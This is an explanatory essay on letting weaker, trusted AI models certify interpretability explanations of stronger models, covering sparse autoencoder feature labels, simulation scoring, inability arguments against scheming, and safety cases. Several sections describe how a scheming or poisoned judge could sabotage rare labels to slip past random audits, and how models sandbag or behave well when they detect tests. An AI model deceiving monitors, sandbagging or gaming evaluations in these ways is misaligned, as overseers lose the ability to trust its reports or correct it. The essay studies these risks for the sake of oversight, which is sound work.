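# Delegating the certification of AI explanations from humans to trusted weaker models

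## What would a weaker model be certifying, and for whom?

Delegated certification is a proposed way to check explanations of artificial intelligence systems when people cannot check them all themselves. People pick a weaker AI model they have reason to trust, test how well it judges explanations, and then let it accept or reject explanations of a stronger model on their behalf. Explanations are needed because nobody writes the inner workings of a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict and produce more of it. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that developers specify how models learn but not what they learn. Interpretability researchers try to find out what models learned, and their work now produces millions of explanations, so somebody has to decide which ones to believe.

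The arrangement has four parties. The *subject model* is the model that needs explaining, usually a strong one that people do not yet trust. The *explainer* writes the explanation, and it may be the subject model itself, another model or an interpretability tool. The *judge* is the weaker model, which checks the explanation against whatever evidence it has about the subject model and passes or fails it. The fourth party is the people who have a decision to make, such as whether to release the subject model or which parts of it to monitor. Certifying an explanation means accepting it as true enough to base that decision on.

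The LessWrong essay *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* gives three options for relying on a neural network's output: verify the output, find grounds to trust the network, or find grounds to trust the training that produced it. Delegated certification mixes these options. People verify some of the judge's verdicts and trust the judge for the rest, hoping they never have to trust the subject model.

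### Activations, features and labels

Much of what a judge would read concerns activations, which are the states of parts of a network while it processes a particular piece of text. When a model processes "the bus stop was empty", each layer computes a long list of numbers for every word. The list for "stop" at one layer is an activation vector, and each position in the list is a neuron. Neurons make poor units of explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

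Researchers therefore train a second, much simpler network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list in a more readable form. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the standard recipe. From an activation vector h with D entries the autoencoder computes a code z with K entries, where K is much larger than D, and from the code it computes a reconstruction ĥ of the original:

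z = f(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = g(W₂z + b₂)

The autoencoder learns the W's and b's, and f and g are simple fixed functions. Training pushes ĥ towards h while keeping almost every entry of z at zero. Each entry of z is a feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) used autoencoders in which fewer than 60 features were active at a time. One of these autoencoders had 131,000 features in total.

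A feature has no label at first, and a label is a guess, in English, at when the feature is active. EleutherAI, the research group behind much of this work, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't".

Papers define "feature" differently, which affects what a judge can certify. Paulo and colleagues mean any entry of z. Barez and colleagues require a feature to predict a concept and have a causal effect on how the model expresses it. They warn that many features extracted by autoencoders may be non-causal or illusory. A judge could therefore be right to certify a label as an accurate description of an entry in z even if that entry plays no part in anything the subject model does.

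### A laboratory with 10,000 labels

Suppose a laboratory has a sparse autoencoder for one layer of a strong model, and an explainer has written a one-line label for each of 10,000 features. The laboratory wants to find the features related to deceiving users so that it can attach alarms to them. Its staff have time to check 500 labels, or 5%, the share Barez and colleagues give as an example when they recommend random human review of automated explanations. The other numbers are invented.

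The staff draw their 500 labels at random. For each label, someone reads a few dozen snippets of text, some on which the feature was active and some on which it was not, and checks whether the label sorts them correctly. The inactive snippets help catch labels that are too broad. For EleutherAI's feature, the label "the word *stop*" fits every active snippet, so a reader who saw only those would accept it, but it also fits "bus stop", where the feature is inactive. The label "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow because it excludes "won't stop", where the feature is active. Suppose the staff accept 400 labels and reject 100.

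The judge now gets the same 500 labels and snippets without the human verdicts. It passes 380 of the 400 labels that the staff accepted and 15 of the 100 that they rejected. The staff find this acceptable and give it the other 9,500. If those resemble the sample, 7,600 are sound and 1,900 are wrong, and the judge passes 7,220 of the sound ones and 285 of the wrong ones. The laboratory therefore gets 7,505 labels that no person has read, of which 3.8% are wrong. If it had accepted all of the explainer's labels, 20% would have been wrong. The 1,995 labels that the judge rejects, including 380 sound ones, go back to the explainer for another try.

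The laboratory then searches the certified labels for anything to do with lying or concealment, attaches its alarms to those features and treats the rest as harmless. At this point, some of the 285 false labels matter much more than others. A wrong label on a feature for semicolons does no harm. But if a feature that is active when the model hides something from its user has been certified as "formal business correspondence", it gets no alarm, and the 3.8% estimate doesn't reveal the gap. The estimate also assumes that the judge errs on the unseen labels about as often as it did on the sample, which is a reasonable assumption if the judge is honest but a poor one if it is deceptive.

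Even a correct verdict certifies only the claim in the label. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, that made the model produce words related to reputation, but the text that activated it had no simple description. A judge that tests labels only against input text could easily reject a label that correctly described this effect. It could also approve an accurate description of a feature's inputs that omits its effect on the output, which a laboratory worried about deception would most want to know.

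### Whose explanation, and true of what?

Feature labels, descriptions of activations and accounts of circuits are all explanations *about* the subject model. To describe an activation, a second model turns an activation vector into a sentence or two. A circuit is a group of components that together produce some behaviour. In one well-known circuit, two attention heads, components that carry information from one place in the text to another, together let a model pick up a pattern from its prompt. The subject model can also produce explanations itself, by stating its reasons when asked or by writing out a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that precedes its answer.

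For either sort, the judge has to tell a faithful explanation from one that is merely plausible. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, defines a faithful explanation as one that reflects the model's underlying computation, and a plausible explanation as one that looks coherent and understandable to people. Suppose a model has memorised the answer to a famous exam problem and, when asked how it got there, writes a clean derivation. The mathematics is right and the reader is convinced, but the model did not use the derivation to reach its answer, so the explanation is plausible and unfaithful. Conversely, "Feature 6,680 was high, which raised the score of this answer" may describe exactly what happened but would satisfy almost nobody. Sun adds a third criterion, utility, which is whether an explanation helps people do what they set out to do,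 and a laboratory looking for deception features needs that too.

The judge has quite different evidence for feature labels and for stated reasons. It can check a feature label against the recorded activations, which show whether the feature was active on "won't stop". For a stated reason, it starts with only more text from the same model. Barez and colleagues recommend testing stated reasons by experiment. If the model claims that some feature drove its output, an experimenter can switch the feature off and see whether the output changes. If it claims to have relied on a piece of information, the experimenter can substitute a different value and see whether the answer changes. A judge that cannot run or read such experiments, and only reads the stated reasons, can assess little beyond their plausibility.

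A subject model that works against its overseers can directly shape the reasons it states, but it has less control over a label that a separate explainer derives from its activations. The distinction is blurry because, as Barez and colleagues note, many explainers of activations begin as copies of the subject model. Asking the subject model is still attractive because it may have access to facts about itself that outsiders cannot recover.

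Certifying a model's explanation is easy to confuse with grading its answer. A fact-checking model may correctly call a claim false but give reasons that played no part in the verdict. A certifier should fail that explanation, even though a grader should pass the answer. A certifier should also pass a faithful explanation of a wrong answer, which may be the most useful kind because it shows where the error occurred.

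The other job is writing the explanation. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) started this line of research with *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, both to write explanations and to score them by predicting a neuron's activity from the explanation alone. The subject model, GPT-2 XL, had 1.5 billion parameters, while GPT-4 has roughly 1.75 trillion by the common estimate, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024) cite in *Automated Interpretability*. Paulo and colleagues likewise used a model of 70 billion parameters, and sometimes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to score labels for subjects of 8 and 9 billion. In these studies strong models judged weaker ones, which is the reverse of what delegated certification needs. It isn't safe to assume that the results carry over, because Atkinson and Feucht report that scores in OpenAI's experiments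 fell steeply as the subject model grew.

### Why delegate at all

The most obvious reason to delegate certification is that there are too many explanations for people to check. In 2023 OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, which was already an old and small model by then. At five minutes each, a person would need 25,600 hours to check them, or about thirteen working years. The vast majority scored poorly on OpenAI's own measure, so nobody could sensibly have accepted them unread. When EleutherAI compared human and machine labels a year later, its models covered 350 features and its one human labeller covered 35.

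*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes enumerative safety as an ambitious dream of the field. The aim is to list all of a model's features, each with an explanation people can understand, and use that list to guarantee that the model will not do dangerous things such as deceive. Such a guarantee requires judging every explanation, though a sample of good ones would be enough for some other purposes.

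Cost supports the same conclusion, because testing explanations costs far more than writing them. Paulo and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a model could write labels for a million features for $200, or $20 per 100,000. Testing the labels with a model of the same size, on 100 snippets each, would cost $588 to $676 per 100,000 features with their cheaper methods, about thirty times as much. The most expensive version of OpenAI's older method, run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would cost $219,100 for the same number of features.

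A strong judge would save people just as many hours as a weak one, so the reasons to prefer a weak one are cost and trust. Small models are cheaper to run. The strongest models are also the ones people most need explained, and having another model of the same kind judge the explanations would leave people with the doubt they started with.

Another reason to delegate is that people may be unable to understand some of the material however much time they have. OpenAI raised the possibility that a neuron represents a single concept that humans do not understand or have no word for, and Barez and colleagues define a concept so that it need not have a natural human description. This seems the weakest reason to delegate. If people cannot follow an explanation, they cannot judge it for their audit sample, and a judge's good record on labels about pronouns and stop signs is weak evidence of how well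 it judges the explanations they cannot follow. A weaker model may also be no better than people at following those explanations.

The question also comes up in two established lines of safety work. In scalable oversight, which studies how to supervise systems that people cannot fully check, *Human arguments and AI control* proposes experiments in which a judge, or a sequence of judges, must answer a hard question about a subject they do not understand, with help from experts. In AI control, which designs safety measures meant to work even if a model is hostile, a weaker trusted model can review the work of a stronger untrusted one, and it might review explanations too.

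Before relying on a judge, people have to establish that it is honest, meaning that it is not working against them, and that it is good at this particular task. Each needs its own evidence. A small model may be too limited to plot anything and still approve every fluent label it is given. A more capable model could agree with the staff on all 500 audited labels and still approve the one false label it had a reason to protect among the other 9,500.

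An honest and skilful judge could still pass explanations that are useless to the people it works for. Atkinson and Feucht mention the worry that an explanation might predict a neuron's behaviour well but be impossible for a human to interpret. Bills and colleagues checked for this and found that people also preferred the high-scoring explanations. That is reassuring about short English phrases written by GPT-4 in 2023, but it doesn't settle whether an explanation that is simple for a weaker model would also be simple for a person.

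## On what grounds can people trust a weaker model as a judge?

A judge that works against the laboratory can score well on the audit sample and give false verdicts only on the labels that matter most. People therefore need a reason other than a good score to believe that the judge is honest. The usual reason is that it is too weak to deceive them.

### The argument from inability

People want to rule out scheming. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) defines it as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, those that differ from what the developers intended. A scheming model hides its aims and abilities from its overseers and plans over several steps. As a judge, it might grade honestly for months and then pass the one false label that keeps a dangerous model in use. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, counts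 this among the kinds of sabotage that developers of very capable models must guard against. A model that helps with automated interpretability could skew the results so that an unsafe model, possibly a version of itself, gets released.

The argument from inability has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A model can deceive its overseers over time only if it understands its situation, can plan, and can act differently when somebody is testing it.
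2. Evaluations show that this model lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. So this model is not deceiving its overseers over time.

The reasoning is valid, and one missing ability is enough. What people can doubt is whether the premises are true.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, gives a more demanding list of prerequisites. He reserves the word "schemer" for a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. Such a model must be situationally aware, meaning that it understands it is a model in training and knows what the training rewards. It must also care about what happens after the current episode, which is roughly the period over which training pushes it to get results, and expect that performing well now will bring power that serves those later goals. Of these three prerequisites, only situational awareness is purely an ability.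 Evaluators can't use an exam to rule out a long-term goal that a model has reason to hide, so they concentrate on what the model can do.

Balesni and colleagues describe testing a model for an ability they call scheming reasoning. An evaluator gives the model a goal and a strong incentive to scheme. The model has the ability if it realises that somebody with opposing goals can interfere, and then pretends to cooperate while waiting for an opportunity, evades oversight, or tries to change the other party's goals.

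The essay *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models* proposes a low-effort version of such a test. Evaluators write a multiple-choice quiz about how a deceptive model should time its betrayal and about the model's own circumstances, such as what fraction of its code people read before running it. They train the model on some of the questions and test it on the rest. A model that still does badly is very unlikely to manage a real betrayal. The essay guesses that GPT-4 would do fairly poorly.

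Balesni and colleagues break the risk into three factors, which makes it easier to see what the argument contributes:

P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(harm | will scheme)

If the first factor is close to zero, nobody needs to estimate the other two. This helps because researchers know much more about measuring a model's capabilities than about measuring its goals. Balesni and colleagues thought in 2024 that arguments about a model's goals could support a case for its safety but were not enough on their own.

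### Harm without a plan

Even if deceiving people over time takes planning, a judge could do much of the same damage without it. Balesni and colleagues cite an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model to insert vulnerabilities into code under certain conditions. The model did not have to devise a plan, because training had given it the habit. Someone could corrupt a judge in the same way by secretly adding training examples in which every explanation containing a certain phrase passes. The judge would then approve such explanations without deceiving anyone in the argument's sense, and a quiz about betrayal would not reveal the problem.

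A model can also cause severe harm by accident, which requires no stealth. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, partly because doing so would take the stealth of a highly skilled human. In response, the paper cites disasters that involved no concealment. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a single bad change had access to a privileged pathway and the ordinary controls failed. A judge has the same kind of access if its verdicts decide which features get alarms.

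The best grounds for trusting a judge come from knowing how it was made. Balesni and colleagues suggest arguing that nobody poisoned the training data, and citing strict security against insiders and suppliers as evidence. A laboratory that trained its own judge may have records of that security, but one that downloaded a small open model probably doesn't, which is a drawback of using cheap public models as judges.

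A commenter on *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models* raised a different objection. Language models learn by imitating human writing, and people often deceive their employers, so a model may pick up deception without being clever enough to invent it. This seems right about single lies. It is less convincing about a judge that has to mislead people on a few chosen labels among thousands while doing well on the rest, because there is little human writing to copy that from. The words "over time" therefore matter in the argument for trusting weak models, which gives good grounds for ruling out a long campaign of deception but much weaker grounds for ruling out a bad habit learned by imitation.

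### Can evaluations show that an ability is missing?

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers prompted it badly. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and poor elicitation makes models look weaker than they are. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. An earlier benchmark had chosen its questions to suit GPT-4.1 and put the same ones to every model. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set like this could understate a model's ability by up to 0.08. The twelve models in the study differed by only 0.13 from worst to best, so the wording of the questions could matter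 more than most of the differences between models.

A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The standard check is to fine-tune the model on correct solutions and then test it on new problems of exactly the same kind. After that training, a model that could solve the new problems would find it very hard to hide that ability. According to Balesni and colleagues, this depends on the model being unable to resist the training, the solutions coming from someone at least as capable as the model would be if it tried, and the new problems closely resembling the old ones. Close resemblance is easy to arrange for multiple-choice questions but much harder for tasks where the model reasons at length or takes many steps.

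Assuming that a weak model can't sandbag would be circular, because sandbagging takes situational awareness and planning, which are the abilities evaluators are testing for. Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by testing a series of models of increasing size. If scores on general tasks rise smoothly with size but the score on scheming reasoning suddenly drops, the model with the lower score may be sandbagging.

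Whether a weaker model can be trusted also depends on how much it can reason before answering. *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models* assumed that a deceptive model must plan its strategy within a single forward pass, the one run of the network that produces a word or part of a word. Another commenter pointed out that models trained by trial and error can learn to spread a plan over many passes, and the author agreed that the assumption fails if a model has a private scratchpad. A laboratory that lets its judge write out its reasoning must therefore test it under the same conditions.

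Google DeepMind has published the most explicit argument from inability, but it did not persuade Barrett and colleagues. DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show stealth or situational awareness on the tasks tested, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use. They also did not rule out sandbagging. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the strongest models of its time. A much weaker judge should be further from the threshold, so the same imperfect tests leave a wider margin for error. This is the main reason to think the argument can work for a judge even if it fails for the model under examination.

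### Judges that recognise a test

The margin has narrowed because models have become good at noticing tests. In September 2025, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, described an experiment that trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about written rules against covert behaviour before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 sets of tests. However, the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this belief itself reduced covert actions. They could not rule out that the model had partly learned to behave well when it suspected a test. Li and colleagues cite a similar trend from Anthropic, which reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test in 20% of cases early in training and 80% by the end.

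Those are strong models, and a laboratory would choose a weaker one as judge. But Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model that Li and colleagues tested, scored 0.76, against 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) also finds awareness of tests in models of just 1 to 14 billion parameters. As the models get larger, the cues that reveal a test shift from the format of the prompt to its context.

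*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models of 7 to 49 billion parameters. It used 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair telling the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference in activations between the two gave a probe that can score new activations. At the best layer of every model, the probe separated test prompts from ordinary conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it suspected a test. So people can't conclude that a judge is unable to recognize tests just because its transcripts never mention them. In the two models whose training stages could be compared, the distinction was already present before fine-tuning.

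These results show that a laboratory can no longer assume a small modern model lacks situational awareness, so the argument from inability now has to rest mostly on the model's inability to plan. They do not show that small models scheme. Test questions look different from ordinary chat, and a model can represent the difference without drawing any conclusion from it. Li and colleagues also asked their models outright whether a transcript came from a test, which measures whether the models can tell when asked, not whether they would think of it themselves.

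People can also test a judge of explanations on its actual work, which is an unusual advantage. The laboratory with 10,000 labels can have the judge grade them all before drawing the 500 that people will check. Nobody knows during grading which labels will be audited, so the judge cannot behave better on those.

This does not help against a judge that acts very rarely. Balesni and colleagues describe a model that acts on only one in 10,000 real opportunities. If a judge sabotaged labels at that rate, there would be a 63% chance that it sabotaged at least one of 10,000 labels, but just under a 5% chance that the 500 audited labels included a sabotaged one.

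### Honesty and competence pull apart

Even if the argument from inability succeeds, it shows only that the judge has no hidden motive. A model too limited to plan a deception may also be too limited to notice that "formal business correspondence" is the wrong label for a feature that is active when the subject model conceals something. *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models* states that the more capable a model is, the less confident people can be that it isn't deceiving them. A laboratory that relies on this argument will therefore trust its weaker models and distrust its stronger ones, even if the stronger ones are well-behaved.

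The tension need not be fatal, because judging explanations and scheming against people require only some of the same abilities. To check a feature label, a judge has to read a few dozen snippets and decide whether a phrase fits them. It doesn't need to know how its developers train models or have long-term goals. Anthropic similarly argues that models that monitor or evaluate other models don't seem to need training on long tasks judged by their outcome, so developers could leave that training out without losing much. Carlsmith also thinks that a good deal of useful safety research does not require optimising over long periods, and that training models towards long-term goals makes scheming more likely.

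A laboratory can try to make a judge that is good at this task and poor at nearly everything scheming requires. It can also restrict how the judge uses its abilities. Balesni and colleagues note that an argument from inability may hold in only one setting. For example, a superhumanly persuasive model could not use that skill if it were deployed as a classifier with no scratchpad. Similarly, a judge that sees one label at a time, remembers nothing afterwards and answers only "pass" or "fail" has little opportunity to plan.

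The restriction has a drawback, because many models judge better when they can reason in writing. The laboratory could instead allow written reasoning and check it for signs of scheming, provided that tests show the judge can neither scheme without writing it down nor disguise scheming in what it writes.

### When the weakest adequate judge is strong enough to scheme

The argument from inability is that people can trust a judge that is too weak to scheme. The judge must also be capable enough to judge well, so the argument applies only to models between those two levels of capability. Stronger subject models probably need better judges, but the level at which scheming becomes possible stays the same, so the range of suitable judges shrinks as subject models improve.

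Nobody knows when the gap between the ability needed to judge explanations and the ability needed to undermine oversight will close. *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models* guesses that when AI makes laboratories progress ten times faster, the untrusted models will be roughly as intelligent as people and the trusted ones somewhat less so. If so, the gap would last well into the period when people need it, at least for explanations of moderate difficulty. In one of Anthropic's sketches of a safety argument, a weaker model labels the subject model's features, and the developers trust it because it set off none of their tests for the ability to sabotage. But Anthropic concedes that labelling the subtlest features might take a model strong enough to undermine oversight. Another model would then have to check that one, and so on, in what Anthropic calls an infinite regress.

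The gap might not close for every label at once. A weak judge could handle labels about punctuation and place names long after it had become useless for labels about concealment, and people could judge the difficult ones themselves. Anthropic mentions a hybrid like this, in which weaker models do part of the labelling. But the difficult labels are likely to be the ones the laboratory cares about most, and the judge may fail to identify which ones it can't handle. To delegate the difficult labels too, people need grounds for trusting the judge that don't depend on its weakness.

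### Track record and training

The most obvious alternative is a track record on the narrow task, which is good evidence of competence, unlike the argument from inability. How well it supports honesty depends on how the judge might misbehave. A judge that deceives at random will eventually show it. Anthropic suggests that an evaluating model that deceives people 1% of the time could change the results by at most 1%, which may be acceptable. That is reasonable for an average score, but in the laboratory's case 1% of the 9,500 unread labels is 95, and a judge that chooses when to deceive needs only one false label to achieve its aim.

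Another ground for trust is the judge's training, which bears on whether the judge would scheme if it could. Anthropic has sketched how developers might argue that a model's fine-tuning did not reward deception, when the model is too capable for them to argue that it can't scheme. The argument rests on a hypothetical experiment in which developers give a model a scratchpad that the training process can't see, and adjust the model until it plans deception between 10% and 90% of the time. A weaker model sorts the scratchpads into deceptive and non-deceptive, and the developers compare the rewards that each group of answers earned. Then they run the fine-tuning and check that deception becomes rarer. If deceptive answers earn less and disappear, the training does not favor deception.

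The sketch has a large gap at its start, since it assumes that the model wasn't already a consistent deceiver before fine-tuning. It also assumes that the scratchpad reflects the model's actual reasoning, when the question at issue is whether such explanations are faithful. Still, the sketch seems more promising for a judge than for most models. A judge needs only simple fine-tuning on short tasks, so there is less training to examine, and the sorting is easy enough for a model that nobody suspects of deception.

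### Looking inside the judge

People could also examine the judge's internals for signs of bad intent, but this requires explanations that somebody has to certify. Suppose the laboratory trains a sparse autoencoder on the judge and obtains 100,000 features. To find any features related to misleading people, it needs a label explaining each one. People can't read all the labels, and the judge can't certify explanations of itself. A still weaker model could certify them, but people would then need grounds to trust that model.

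The regress can stop wherever people have grounds for trust that don't rest on another model's explanations. They could label the judge's features with a model so weak that the argument from inability clearly covers it. This works if those features are easier to label than the subject model's, which is plausible but not certain when the judge is much smaller. People could also examine a short list of features by hand. In Anthropic's sketch, the weaker model makes this list by picking out the features that seem related to deception or harmful plans. But a dangerous feature with a harmless label would never reach the list.

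Tests with planted defects seem to give the firmest grounds for trusting a judge. One team trains a model to misbehave in certain situations, and a second team, which doesn't know what the defect is, tries to find it with the tools it would use on a real model. In Anthropic's proposal, the developers also switch off the suspicious features and check that the misbehaviour stops. Because people built the defect, they know the right answer and don't have to accept on trust that a feature "means" deception. To test a judge this way, they could train some copies of it to pass false labels on a particular subject and see whether they can tell these copies from honest ones by examining their internals. Natural misbehaviour may not resemble the planted kind, however, and Anthropic lists this among the proposal's limits.

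A probe like the one Heidari and colleagues built doesn't use verbal labels, because people build it from examples and test it on new ones. But it may respond to something that merely accompanies deception in those examples, so it needs the same trial against planted defects before people can rely on it.

### A safety case for the judge

Engineers combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. For a judge, the argument might be that the model can't plan a long deception, that its training gave it no incentive to deceive, that it sees only one label at a time, and that examiners caught the copies of it in which defects had been planted. The case would also have to show separately that the model judges well enough. No single piece of evidence is conclusive, but several would have to fail together for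 the judge to do serious harm unnoticed.

Nobody has yet produced a safety case that conclusively shows a capable model can be trusted. Anthropic says that none of its sketches of such a case fully succeeds. Barrett and colleagues argue that observing a model's behaviour cannot by itself give enough assurance for very high-stakes decisions, and that developers should also show evidence of how they built and managed the system. Their review took six people about a day a week for three months. For a single judge, that is much less time than the thirteen working years it would take to read one explanation for every neuron in GPT-2.

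A judge's safety case may also last longer than one for a commercial product. DeepMind's case relied on a model lacking certain abilities, and Barrett and colleagues worry that developers are trying to build many of those abilities. A laboratory can leave its judge unchanged, so a sound argument that the judge cannot scheme still holds after the next release. The argument that the judge is competent might not hold, because each new subject model may need explanations of a kind the old judge has never assessed.

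## What does it show when a judge can predict behaviour from an explanation?

Even a judge that the laboratory believes to be honest needs a way to tell true labels from false ones, and nobody has a list of correct labels to compare them with. The laboratory does have a record of when each feature was active. The usual test hides this record from the judge, gives it a label and some text, and asks it to predict what the feature did. If the label is true, the predictions should be good, but they can also be good for other reasons.

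### Predicting activations token by token

Bills and colleagues introduced this kind of test, which researchers call simulation. The judge reads a label and then a passage divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it predicts how active the feature was, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. A program then compares the predictions p with the true activations a, across all the tokens in all the test passages. The simulation score is their Pearson correlation:

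r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[ Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)² ]

Here ā and p̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the true activations, and a score of 0 means they are no better than chance.

Take the feature that is active on "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't", and the five-token sentence "Don't stop at that stop". With invented numbers, a judge's predictions from two different labels might look like this:

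| Token | True activation | Predicted from "the word *stop*" | Predicted from "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stop | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| at | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| that | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stop | 0 | 8 | 1 |

For "the word *stop*", the averages are 1.6 and 3.2, the numerator is 38.4, and the two sums under the root are 51.2 and 76.8. The score is 38.4 / √(51.2 × 76.8), or 0.61. The more accurate label scores 0.99. Doubling every prediction would change neither score, so the judge has to get the pattern right but not the scale.

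A high correlation shows that the judge knows when the feature is active. It doesn't show that the judge knows what the feature does. Bills and colleagues also devised a stricter test, which Atkinson and Feucht describe. The experimenter runs the subject model with a neuron's real activations replaced by the judge's predictions, and measures how far the model's outputs move:

ablation score = 1 − D(predicted activations) / D(average activation)

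D is the average distance between the altered model's outputs and the original's. The score is 1 if the judge's predictions work as well as the real activations, and 0 if they work no better than a constant. This test takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

### Cheaper tests with yes-or-no answers

An autoencoder feature is inactive on almost all text, so Paulo and colleagues argue that a label should mainly help the judge tell where the feature is active, and that predicting how strongly it is active matters less. They proposed four tests on this basis that need less compute, including detection and fuzzing. In detection, the judge reads a label and a whole passage and decides whether the feature was active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the judge decides whether they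 fit the label.

Detection is less strict, because the judge doesn't have to identify the token on which the feature was active. Given the label "the word *stop*", the judge would correctly say that the feature was active somewhere in "Don't stop at that stop", even though it was not active on the second "stop". A label that names the right tokens but ignores their context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using both.

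The usual score for such verdicts is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of positive examples accepted + share of negative examples rejected)

Balanced accuracy matters when there are more examples of one kind than the other. With 20 positive examples and 5 negative ones, a judge that always answers "yes" is right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as guessing.

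### What high scores missed in 2023

In early work, Bills and colleagues varied the size of the subject model, the explainer and the judge, and all three affected the scores. Scores fell for larger subject models. Atkinson and Feucht report that larger explainers wrote slightly better labels and that larger judges predicted activations better, though still less well than people. The judge's size matters for delegation because a weaker judge is likely to give the same label a lower score. If it rejects a label, the label may be false, or the judge may not be good enough to use it.

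Scores also depend on what people try to label. Individual neurons in one layer of GPT-2 XL averaged 0.147. Bills and colleagues then searched that layer for weighted combinations of neurons that were easy to label, and these averaged 0.718.

More than 1,000 single neurons nevertheless had labels that scored at least 0.8, meaning that, according to GPT-4, the judge, the labels accounted for most of the text on which the neurons were most active. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 of these labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one in a sentence. They also collected sentences that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the active text fitted the label.

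The neurons were active on only 64% of the text that matched their labels, and only 50% of the text that activated them matched the labels. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active in a sentence about a Wednesday but not in one about a Thursday. The labels were still far better than randomly chosen ones. But within this high-scoring group, a higher simulation score was not associated with greater accuracy (the correlation was −0.1).

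Huang and colleagues explain how a label that is wrong about half of what it covers can get a perfect score on the simulation test. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but its label is "year 2000 and 2001". The test used ten passages, five on which the neuron was highly active and five drawn at random. The error shows up only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of catching the error is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

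Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons had the effects that their labels suggested. For example, GPT-2 XL can correctly complete "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron represents the year, giving it the value it has for "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001 to the original prompt. They ran several tests of this kind, on numbers, verbs, places and expressions of time. Except in the tests on numbers, changing the neurons with the most relevant labels had about as much effect as changing neurons picked at random. They found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way.

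These results come from single neurons in an old model, so the error rates may not apply to the laboratory's autoencoder features. The argument about "2001" still applies, because it holds for any label that makes a false claim about something rare.

Vague labels cause a different problem. More than 30% of the labels in OpenAI's release contained the words "related to". A label such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" doesn't specify whether pasta counts, so the judge has to decide, and its score then measures its interpretation as well as the label. Someone who reads the same label more broadly would make different predictions.

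### Predicting answers to new questions

Explanations of a model's behaviour need a different test, because there may be no single feature whose activations the judge can predict. The common test is simulatability, which measures how well someone can predict the subject model's outputs using its explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward from counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, the judge gets an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the judge gets the original input, output and explanation, and predicts the model's output for a changed input. The counterfactual form is more demanding, because an explanation that only gives away the original answer doesn't help much.

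*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that tests whether explanations help a judge at all in predicting a model's answers. It consists of yes-or-no questions on twelve topics related to safety, such as power seeking, sycophancy and hiring decisions. Each question is a short scenario with five variable phrases, and some phrases appear only in the test questions. The questions have no objectively right answer, because if they did, an explanation could help the judge just by teaching the subject. A general calculus lesson, for example, would help a judge predict a competent model's answers to calculus problems without revealing anything about the model.

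The subject models had 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the judge was GPT-4. For each test question, GPT-4 saw ten similar questions with the subject model's answers and explanations of those answers. It then predicted the probability that the subject model would answer "yes" to the new question. It never saw an explanation of the new answer. If the true probability is y and the prediction is q, the error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

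error = y ln(y/q) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − q))

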